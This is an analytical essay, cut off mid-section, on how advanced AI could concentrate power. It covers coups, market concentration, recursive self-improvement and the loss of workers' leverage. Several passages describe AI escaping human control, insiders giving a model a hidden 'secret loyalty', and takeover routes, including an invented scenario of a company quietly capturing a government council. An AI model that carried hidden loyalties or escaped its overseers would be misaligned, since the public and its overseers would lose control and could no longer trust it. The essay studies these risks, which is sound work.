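# Concentration of power from AI, and the political checks on it

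## What does it mean for AI to concentrate power?

Concentration of power from AI is the possibility that advanced AI will let a small number of people make decisions that many people now share, and leave everyone else with fewer means of stopping them. These "controllers" would be the company executives and owners, officials, and heads of state who decide what an AI system learns to do and who may use it. The concern rests on the observation that rulers and owners have always needed many other people to get anything done.

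Power here means the ability to carry out one's decisions even when others object. A check is anything that lets other people block, correct or remove someone who holds power, such as an election, a court order, a strike or a soldier's refusal to fire. Power concentrates when fewer people make a growing share of the important decisions and others have fewer ways to stop them. Both conditions are necessary. A few officials at the US Federal Reserve, for example, have great discretion over the economy, but Congress delegated that discretion for stated purposes and can take it back.

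Extreme power concentration is the limiting case, in which a very small group makes nearly all important decisions about the future. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives figures that show how far the world is from this. Power is already unevenly distributed, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion, or 0.6% of the $110 trillion world product. Even that figure overstates Walmart's share of the world economy, because its revenue includes everything it pays to suppliers.

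### Four things that go under one name

Market share is the most familiar kind of concentration. A company might sell most of the AI that businesses use and set the price, yet still obey every law and fail to get the legislation it wants.

Political influence is the ability to shape what a government does while the government stays formally in charge. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes wealth becoming so concentrated that a small group effectively sets policy and ordinary citizens have no economic leverage. He uses John D. Rockefeller's fortune as a benchmark, which was about 2% of US GDP at the time. Elon Musk's fortune, roughly $700 billion when the essay appeared, already exceeded 2% of US GDP by then.

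Seizing a state means taking control of its government outside the law, most obviously through a coup. A head of state can also do it from within by dismantling courts and elections one at a time, though Hadshar admits that the line between this and ordinary democratic backsliding is blurry and political.

Finally, AI systems could escape human control, leaving no person in charge. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, separates harms in which a malicious operator uses an obedient AI against society from harms in which an AI that its operator no longer controls is in conflict with everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that human misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. A would-be dictator needs AI that obeys him, so research that makes AI more obedient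 could reduce the danger of escape but increase the danger that someone uses AI to seize power. One of Hadshar's reasons for hope is that people who suspect their AI might turn on them will hesitate to use it to seize power. She also warns that many scenarios would involve some human and some machine control, and says that some precautions, such as audits that look for tampering with a model's goals, help against both dangers.

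The remedies also differ. Breaking up a dominant company does not restrain a president who commands an army of drones. Hadshar points out that closer government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company executive to seize power but easier for a government official to do so.

Scholars have approached the concentration of power in several ways. Competition economists study market share, including what it costs to enter a market, who can raise prices, and whether rivals catch up. Political economists ask why people with power ever share it, and look for the answer in what rulers need from the people they rule. Political philosophers ask what is wrong with one person having power over another, and *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) asks this about the companies behind advertising and social media algorithms. Catastrophic-risk researchers, among them Bengio and Hadshar, start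 from the worst outcomes and work back to causes. This method can lead to conclusions that the evidence does not yet support, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate support for every step, since showing that one step can happen does not prove the whole path. These approaches also give conflicting advice. Bengio observes that if governments licensed only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems, they would limit access to those systems but might give the people who control the laboratories "dangerously excessive power".

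### Why many people share power today

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Hadshar uses these numbers to argue that whoever leads an undertaking of that size has to find those people, pay them and convince them that the work is at least tolerable. Any of them may refuse, leak, strike or leave.

Even a selfish government has some reason to look after its citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less. Amodei thinks democracies ultimately rest on the economy's need for the whole population. He argues that dictators depend on people too, since they need human beings to carry out their orders and there are limits to how inhumane most of them are willing to be.

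Formal checks on power depend on an informal one, the cooperation of the people who carry them out. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the devices that writers in the republican tradition (a school of thought about freedom, unrelated to any modern party) have favoured for keeping government from becoming too powerful. They include a constitution, regular elections, limited terms of office, laws that bind the lawmakers, separate courts, a duty to give reasons and, supporting all of these, citizens who keep watch. A court has no troops, so it can stop a president only when clerks, officers and civil servants act on its ruling.

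Rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation is not a strong protection. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and relied on people to carry out the killings. Most of the billions of people who live without free elections live in economies that run on human labour. One person's refusal achieves little, so enough people have to refuse at once and know that others will too. The need for cooperation therefore sets an outer limit on what a ruler can do, but it does not guarantee decent government.

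AI could weaken that limit. An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and the few that train the most capable ones are called frontier developers. Training and running models takes compute, or computing capacity, which is mostly in big data centres. Anyone with enough compute can run many copies of a model at once as an AI workforce, doing work that people would otherwise do. This workforce does not go on strike and has no family in the crowd. Several theories, including "gradual disempowerment" and "the intelligence curse", address how much bargaining power people would lose.

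An AI workforce would not strengthen everyone equally, because access to the best models may remain limited to a few people or organizations. Developers already use some models they have not released. A developer's capability lead is the gap between its best AI and its rivals', measured in months or in output. Many of the more alarming scenarios assume that this lead could grow suddenly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress becomes very fast.

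### Who could gain

Amodei says he worries most about those with the best access to AI, those who already hold the most political power and those with a record of repression. He puts four groups in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and its government is autocratic and already uses AI for surveillance, including of the Uyghurs.
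2. Democracies that compete in AI. He wants them to have AI weapons and intelligence tools against autocracies. But the tools need so few operators that a government might get round the safeguards, such as the US limits on searches and on domestic use of the army, that keep soldiers and spies from turning on the population.
3. Other undemocratic states with large data centres. They cannot build frontier models, though they could confiscate the machines on their soil and run models on them.
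4. AI companies. They have the data centres, the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. They lack a state's legitimacy and its infrastructure, so much of what they would have to do would be illegal or would at least look very suspicious.

Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, calls the last entry "somewhat awkward to say". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted that passage in its 26 January report on the essay. In February, he told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

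Amodei's position at Anthropic is a reason to treat the order of his list with care. The company supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. A list with Beijing at the top and AI companies at the bottom suits both policies, though that doesn't make it wrong. A bigger problem is that the list conflates how a government treats its own people with how likely it is to dominate other countries. An autocracy could use AI to make itself impossible to remove without seeking to dominate its neighbours. Amodei fears both outcomes, but evidence for the domestic one, which is plentiful in China's case, doesn't establish the other.

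The list also ranks institutions, but the danger he describes comes from people inside them. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", because one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's help. That could happen in any of the four institutions. Hadshar expects control of companies and ministries to narrow in the same way as AI takes over their employees' work.

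### Three routes

Hadshar divides the ways to extreme concentration into power grabs, economic forces and interference with what people are able to know.

In a power grab, a group uses AI to take over an existing institution. The main example is an army that relies on AI systems. A head of state might have them built to obey him instead of the law, or an intruder with much better AI might hack them. A developer's insiders might also give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its users. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a full report on coups of this sort. In a more speculative version, a group has such a large lead in skilled AI labour that it can outwit or outbuild a whole country without an army. Even a successful power grab would fall short of extreme concentration, because no single institution today, including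 the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

Economic forces could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it, and perhaps without anyone breaking the law. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, the government would have less selfish reason to care about its voters, though elections might carry on as before. In the most extreme scenario, one country or company might outgrow the rest of the world combined. Hadshar says it would have to start with over half of world output, give up gains from trade, keep its technology from spreading, and accept that a faction within it might later outgrow the rest in the same way. She calls the economic scenarios "quite speculative", which seems fair.

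Interference with knowledge weakens people's ability to resist. They cannot organise against something they don't know about, and secrecy or the speed of events may keep them from finding out. Advice from AI systems could favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody checked the effects of training. Well-funded groups could use AI to lobby each legislator individually. Researchers have studied this route the least of the three, and Hadshar doubts that it would be enough on its own to concentrate power.

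She worries most that money, control of institutions and confusion will reinforce each other. Money buys political influence, control of an institution brings more money, and confusion protects whoever has either. Her profile includes an invented story in which a US company called Apex AI supplies the systems and advisers for a government council on AI. By 2035 its executives could seize the council outright, but they don't, because their systems already draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and determine what the other members see. The story isn't evidence that anything like this will happen, but it illustrates how people who watch only for coups might miss this kind of takeover.

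All three routes assume AI that can do much of skilled human work, and some also need a large capability lead. Either condition might not be met. Hadshar allows that AI may never become very good at persuasion or research, that rivals may keep pace with the leader, and that voters, the press and people who are already powerful will fight to keep what they have.

### Would it be wrong under a kind ruler?

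Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to object to concentrated power even if the controllers cure diseases, see that everyone is fed and mostly leave people alone. He defines domination as subjection to a power that can interfere with you at will, whether or not it does, and freedom as the absence of domination. Hamilton quotes Pettit's three conditions for domination: the stronger party is able to interfere, it can do so at will and with impunity, and the interference affects choices that the weaker party is in a position to make.

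The usual illustration is a slave whose master happens to be lenient. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, this slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, which is hard to accept. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Republicanism* gives both this example and that of a colony neglected by its imperial rulers. It cites Joseph Priestley's 1769 remark about the lightly taxed Americans that a power that could compel them to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

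Some philosophers, including Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. Republican theorists reply that a master's subjects become more secure if his character improves or if his power over them is reduced, but only reducing his power makes them free. By this argument, finding trustworthy people to run the frontier AI developers would not make anyone free, because the developers would keep their power over others.

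Republican theorists disagree about what would reduce this domination. Some want effective rules that everybody knows and that hold up when circumstances change, while others want the people affected to control the power, directly or indirectly. A developer's published rules for its own models would meet neither standard as long as the developer could rewrite them at will. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could lessen domination, since an algorithm has no will and leaves officials less discretion. Their argument requires that citizens can challenge the algorithm's decisions and that it does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". A secretly loyal model would not meet that last condition at all.

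An opposing view is that outcomes are what matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy separates instrumental justifications, which compare democracy's results with those of other methods, from intrinsic ones, which find value in the method itself. *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism* (Destri 2020) treats these as the two main positions open to democrats. Hadshar concedes in a note that a strict instrumentalist has no complaint against a benevolent dictator who can permanently ensure that people live well. She also gives the case for optimism. AI might produce so much wealth that people without any say live better than today's richest, and a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents. A single developer with no rivals would face no pressure to skimp on safety.

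She is not persuaded, and most of her reasons are also about outcomes. People willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and those who begin with good intentions face no penalty for abandoning them. A small group may also make its own moral blind spots permanent, as the Victorians or the Romans would have done. Human dictators die, but a government run by AI might preserve a dictator's values indefinitely after his death. Bengio adds that dictators tend to act with too much confidence on a single reading of events, whereas democracies have to weigh several. He compares the two to rival statistical methods. The analogy proves little, but the worry about unchecked error doesn't depend on it.

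So an instrumentalist can oppose extreme concentration on most of the same occasions as a republican, because the dictator's defence depends entirely on the word "permanently", and nobody knows how to guarantee permanence. They would still weigh the trade-offs differently. If a few controllers offered a cure for cancer ten years early in return for irrevocable powers, the instrumentalist would want to know the odds of abuse, while Pettit's republican would count the loss of freedom from the day of the bargain, even if abuse never came.

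## How concentrated is control of AI, and could one developer pull away?

Whether anyone will be able to offer such a bargain depends partly on how few companies control AI now and whether one of them could get far ahead of the rest.

### From chips to personal agents

AI reaches users through a chain of suppliers. Chip companies sell processors to cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out compute to developers, who use it to train and run their models. Developers then need a way to reach people, such as a phone, a search engine or office software. The newest link is the personal agent, an AI system that acts on its user's behalf, such as by sending emails and buying things.

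Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that looking at models alone is misleading, because competing models may run on the same company's cloud and the same supplier's chips. Nvidia is the most important chip supplier and also has a strong position in the software used with its processors. Its share of chip sales is an imperfect measure of its power, though, because sales figures leave out the AI processors, called TPUs, that Google designs and keeps for its own data centres. Google now sells some TPUs to other operators too. These sales contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

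The best recent figures are for cloud services. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that the market was worth $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, or 61% in total. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives 4% each for Oracle and Alibaba, 3% for SpaceX and its AI business xAI, and 2% each for Anthropic and CoreWeave. Only about a third of the market is AI-specific services, so a company's share of AI computing could differ considerably from its share of the cloud market.

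Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of AI model use by businesses and other organisations.

Companies tend to publish user counts for their consumer apps, but these counts don't show market shares because many people use more than one app. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Other companies' software also sends Google's own models almost 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

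Personal agents are so new that market shares would mean little. Von Thun recounts in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined Google and Microsoft in offering these agents over a few months in 2026.

### How concentrated is that?

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so a market that two firms split 80–20 scores 6,800, while one they split evenly scores 5,000.

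Menlo's 88% is a combined share, and the index depends on how the three firms divide it. An equal split, with 29.3% each, gives the lowest sum of squares, about 2,580. The small firms in the remaining 12% add a little more. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission's 2023 merger guidelines class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so enterprise AI would easily qualify. The threshold helps officials decide which mergers to worry about, and a market can exceed it without any firm having abused its position.

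Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, one of the three firms, and its 2025 figure is already old in this market. Synergy's series is newer and doesn't come from an Anthropic investor, but it measures cloud services instead of models. The squares of the three largest cloud shares add up to 1,293, and adding the five smaller companies makes 1,342. Even if the remaining 24% belonged to six firms with 4% each, the index would be only 1,438, so the cloud market is below the US threshold.

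The cloud market also became slightly less concentrated over the year. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three points, while Amazon lost three and Microsoft lost one. This implies that the three largest shares a year earlier were 29%, 20% and 13%, and the squares of those shares add up to 1,410. The combined share of the three hardly moved, from 62% to 61%, so most of the change came from Google catching up with the other two. Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, which suggests that a company with enough money can still enter the market. But both are AI developers moving into cloud services, so the same companies now appear at more than one link of the chain.

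The index assumes that the firms in a market are independent, but many AI firms are one another's suppliers, customers and investors. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chip company's processors. Under this arrangement, called circular financing, the chip company reports $10 billion in sales and the developer gets its computers, but no outside customer has yet paid for any AI. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, warned that such deals make it hard to tell real demand from money circulating within the industry, and that one company was becoming "the de facto bank of AI". Asianet Newsable's *Concerns Grow Over AI Market Power Concentration and Systemic Risks* quotes her as adding that this is "not necessarily fraud".

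Circular financing could either increase or reduce concentration. A supplier that also lends to and invests in developers can decide which of them get compute, and may gain a say in how they operate. But it often has reason to keep several customers in business, since a single surviving developer could bargain down its prices. If demand is lower than expected, firms that look like separate competitors could fail together, and those with profits from search or online shopping would be best placed to buy what was left.

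### Competition, and what might end it

For now, AI developers compete hard. The top place on public benchmarks has changed hands repeatedly, and prices for a given level of performance have fallen steeply. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have usually been months behind the best closed models. They are an unusually strong protection against a monopolist because nobody can recall them once people have copies.

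Followers can catch up partly because building a given level of AI takes less compute over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the rate. In one, the compute required for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, falls by a factor of three a year. In another, the compute required for the whole process falls by a factor of ten a year. A developer with a third of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's present model in about a year at the slower rate, or about six months at the faster one.

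That assumes the follower learns the leader's methods or works them out for itself. Even then, it may gain less from them than the leader does. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that better methods cut compute needs by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If that is right, developers with little compute will fall behind even if all developers publish their methods.

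Outsiders can only compare the models they know about, which leaves out unreleased ones. The clearest evidence about unreleased models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They learned of three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. So an open-weight model four months behind the best released model may be further behind the best model in existence.

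Agents could also make customers less willing to switch to a rival. Someone who prefers another company's chatbot can open it in another tab. Switching agents is more work, because the user has to give the new one access to their bank, calendar, email and social media accounts, then put up with its mistakes while it learns their preferences. Economists call such obstacles switching costs. A firm whose customers face high switching costs can raise its prices or lower its quality further before they leave. Businesses face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Marciniak points out that they adapt their data, security procedures and staff training to one supplier.

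Von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He thinks companies that already own popular products have an unfair advantage, since Google can put its agent into Search and Android, Meta into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft into Office. They can also keep rival agents off those products. But he accepts that the market for agents is still competitive and that many of the harms he fears are only starting to appear. He also thinks models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so developers want agents to help them keep customers. The argument that agents will lock customers in is plausible and has good precedents in social media and search, but so far it is a forecast. An agent that can manage all of someone's accounts might also be able to help that person switch to a competitor, if the companies involved allowed it.

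Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, told an audience at Yale that among firms that buy AI, only the larger ones can afford to keep investing in advanced systems. He also said that a few AI companies might capture a disproportionate share of the gains. Legislators and competition authorities have some power over these outcomes, and von Thun wants them to make AI agents interoperable before one firm dominates.

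### How a small lead becomes a large one

The faster AI improves, the more advantage a developer gets from being a few months ahead. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one *L* months behind the other, and the useful output of their AI doubles every *d* months. The leader then has 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's output. With a four-month lead, that is 2^(4/12), or about 1.26 times, if output doubles every 12 months, and 2^4, or 16 times, if it doubles every month.

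A company could cope with a rival that had 26% more AI labour, but it would be in serious trouble if the rival had 16 times as much, and a government might be too. Exclusive access to an AI workforce that large is one way a small group might attempt a coup.

The lead in months stays constant in this example, but it could also grow. Suppose the leader doubles its pace and the follower keeps its old pace. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so a four-month lead has grown to sixteen months.

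Money can widen a lead in a similar way. Better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues think such effects are "self-evidently already occurring" inside individual firms. Research also requires compute. By one estimate they cite, OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A developer with less compute can test fewer ideas, however good its researchers are.

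Successful companies have always reinvested their profits, but AI might be different because the product could do the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make this argument most fully in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They say that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. The faster growth has little effect while AI does a tiny share of the work, but the effect becomes enormous soon after that share stops being tiny.

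A made-up example shows why the change could seem sudden. If human research effort stays at 100 units while AI's contribution starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold each year, the total goes from 101 to 110, 200 and then 1,100. Total effort grows by 9% in the first year, 82% in the second and 450% in the third, even though AI's contribution grows at a constant rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

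The example assumes that AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour and that more labour always gives more progress. Most of the disagreement is about those two assumptions.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

AI that helps with AI research creates a feedback loop, but Sienicki and Sienicki observe that positive feedback does not by itself imply runaway growth, since shortages of compute, energy, data or time for experiments may limit it. Cunningham and colleagues turn this point into a testable condition.

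They start with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the percentage growth rate of efficiency keeps rising while everything from outside, such as staff and compute, stays fixed. For that to happen, a doubling of efficiency has to more than double the rate at which new improvements arrive. The authors express this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Their basic condition is:

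*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *b* is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on capabilities. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* has been well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The loop through AI, *b* × *c*, has to exceed the gap between *a* and 1. If *a* and *c* were both 0.5, for instance, *b* would have to exceed 1.

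Cunningham and colleagues quantify a version of this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to meet the condition. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about four times as productive, while a 9% gain would make it only 2.4 times as productive.

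By this estimate, AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. The 9% has reportedly been rising, though, so it might pass the threshold soon. The estimate is a back-of-the-envelope calculation and lacks some of the most important data, including how much compute developers spend on running AI for research.

Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one of them, training would become only twice as efficient even if that process came to need no compute. Progress would then depend on the process AI can't help with. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A developer could pull far ahead in making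 its models more efficient without being much better at running factories or persuading voters.

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence so far. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

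People still run the research at Anthropic, mostly with AI as an assistant. Staff who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the sample size and question framing of such surveys, and noted that its own earlier research had found people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Even if the answers were accurate, progress would not speed up by the same factor. If coding took half the time of a project, making it 12 times faster would finish the project only about 1.8 times as fast.

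The doubling is quite uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes two more of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal pace look like an acceleration.

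Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He also said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say how much. The article also reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. This counts against the idea that Anthropic was simply advertising before its planned stock market launch. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it studies give it access and free use of models.

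Before METR's report, there were good reasons to doubt that a research feedback loop had caused the recent jump in performance. In the spring of 2026, Todd considered that explanation for the leap Anthropic made with its Mythos model in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought others more plausible, including that the model was simply much larger, since it cost about five times as much to use. METR's finding about training compute weakens the size explanation for the whole period since October 2025. Todd has since extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and projects that Claude, the company's AI, will lead its internal research by mid-2027. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that projection in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and treats METR's report as confirmation that developers are running out of time to prevent a catastrophe. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt,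 an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Mowshowitz is more alarmed than the evidence warrants. A company that works twice as fast with AI does not necessarily meet the condition set by Cunningham and colleagues, which is that each improvement brings the next one sooner with staff and compute held fixed. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its researchers said they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times and were not confident. The paper and METR's report are also not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR and METR helped to fund the paper. The paper's 9% estimate predates the report. An estimate that used Anthropic's internal data would be useful, but only Anthropic and perhaps METR could produce one.

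METR's evidence also covers only one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's rivals are speeding up as much, its lead in months isn't growing, though by the formula above each of those months is worth more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements that developers share can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single developer is. A developer that then cut itself off to protect its secrets would slow down. If one developer's own self-improvement loop were strong enough, secrecy would slow it much less, and it could pull away from the others.

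### Outgrowing the world

A developer far ahead of its rivals is still a small part of the world economy, so it would need much more than a capability lead to outgrow everyone else combined.

Suppose an actor starts with 1% of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's begins at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 2/1.03, or 1.94, each year. It reaches 1 to 1 after about 7 years, when the actor has half of world output. After about 14 years it is 99 to 1. The result changes a great deal with the growth rates:

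| Actor's yearly growth | Rest of the world's yearly growth | Years from 1% to half of world output | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 7 | 14 |
| 100% | 30% | 11 | 21 |
| 30% | 3% | 20 | 39 |
| 10% | 3% | 70 | 140 |

Any of several assumptions could fail:

- The actor has to begin with 1% of world output, about $1.1 trillion a year. The entire cloud market had revenues of $558 billion in the 12 months to September 2026.
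- It has to keep doubling. If it stopped after five years and then grew no faster than anyone else, it would stay at about 22%. Software can double quickly, but power stations, mines and chip factories take years to build.
- Everyone else has to stay at 3%. An actor that sells its products makes its customers richer, and one that refuses to sell loses the income that pays for its growth.
- As in Hadshar's scenario, its technology must not spread, here for more than a decade.
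- Its products must keep their value. When something becomes abundant its price usually falls, so a company could produce a thousand times as much AI labour without earning a thousand times as much.
- Governments have to let it happen. They can tax the actor, regulate it, cut off its chips or electricity, or seize its data centres, and they would have years of warning.

The last assumption looks weakest if the actor is a company, and less weak if it is a powerful state, because no government can simply tax a powerful state. Hadshar's scenario starts with an actor that has over half of world output. This one can start from 1% only because it assumes the actor has a huge growth advantage and keeps it for 14 years.

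### Why power might stay spread out

Some people expect power to stay distributed without special measures, and the market evidence gives them a reasonable case. Several developers have built frontier models, and each has a strong reason to release its own before the others do. Methods spread as employees change jobs, researchers publish and competitors study each other's products. Customers have been able to switch between developers. Suppliers also constrain developers somewhat, because a developer that can't make its own chips or generate its own power has to stay on good terms with companies that can. TelecomTV quotes John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, describing AI developers as "both partners and competitors" of the big cloud companies.

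This case is strongest if AI improves at a steady pace and developers release most of what they build, because a leader's advantage then stays modest and others have time to react. It is weaker if companies keep their best models internal, where rivals can't copy them and customers can't buy them. It also assumes that many separate firms amount to many separate centres of power. There is some reason to doubt that in the cloud market, where three companies have about three-fifths of the market and could keep it even if the top-ranked AI model changed many times.

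Competition among developers does not protect everyone else either. Five evenly matched companies would have trouble dominating one another, but all five might sell AI workers to the same employers and governments.

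## What happens to people's leverage if AI does their work?

An employer or government that can buy AI to do its work needs fewer human workers, largely regardless of how many companies sell the AI. Several economists and AI researchers think ordinary people could lose much of their political power this way, even if nobody staged a coup and no AI developer pulled ahead.

### What people gain from being needed

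Labour most obviously earns people wages, which let them boycott a company, donate to a campaign or leave a job they find objectionable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts labour's share of US GDP at about 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. Hadshar pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that labour is also hard to confiscate. A government can lock up a surgeon, but it can't take her skill and give it to one of its supporters, as it could with her house. If AI did her work for less, the money would go to the AI's owner, and she might have nothing comparable to sell.

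Governments also depend on taxes from those wages, which is one reason even selfish governments fund schools and hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Most people also pay their taxes without being forced to, and collecting taxes would be much harder without this cooperation. If most revenue came from a few AI companies instead, the government would mainly need to keep those companies in business to fund itself.

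A strike puts pressure on an employer by stopping work that the employer can't get done any other way. It would put little pressure on a company whose AI could take over that work the same day. The same goes for a general strike against a government.

The state's need for soldiers has also given poor people leverage over it. A government that needs many motivated soldiers has to avoid antagonising their families, and Kulveit and colleagues list this need as one historical reason for public education and wider political rights. Automated weapons would reduce the number of recruits a government needs, and so the number of families it has to keep on its side.

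People who are given orders can refuse them, or carry them out slowly and badly. Much of this happens in small ways, as when an official decides how strictly to apply a rule. AI systems that worked as intended would do this only if their operators wanted them to. If AI replaced officials, fewer people inside the government would know enough to expose its secrets.

These kinds of leverage would probably not disappear together. Office work looks easier to automate than physical work, so a government might be able to do without its clerks long before it could do without its soldiers or electricians. People's bargaining power might even rise at first. While machines do most of a job but not all of it, their work depends on the people who do the rest, and a strike by a few of those people could be very disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek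 and Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages are a poor guide to whether people's leverage is safe.

### Why rulers share power

Selectorate theory is a well-known account in political science of what rulers need from the people they rule. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) summarize it in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*. They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the leader's essential supporters, and the winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate that chose his successor consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but Hussein's survival depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan.

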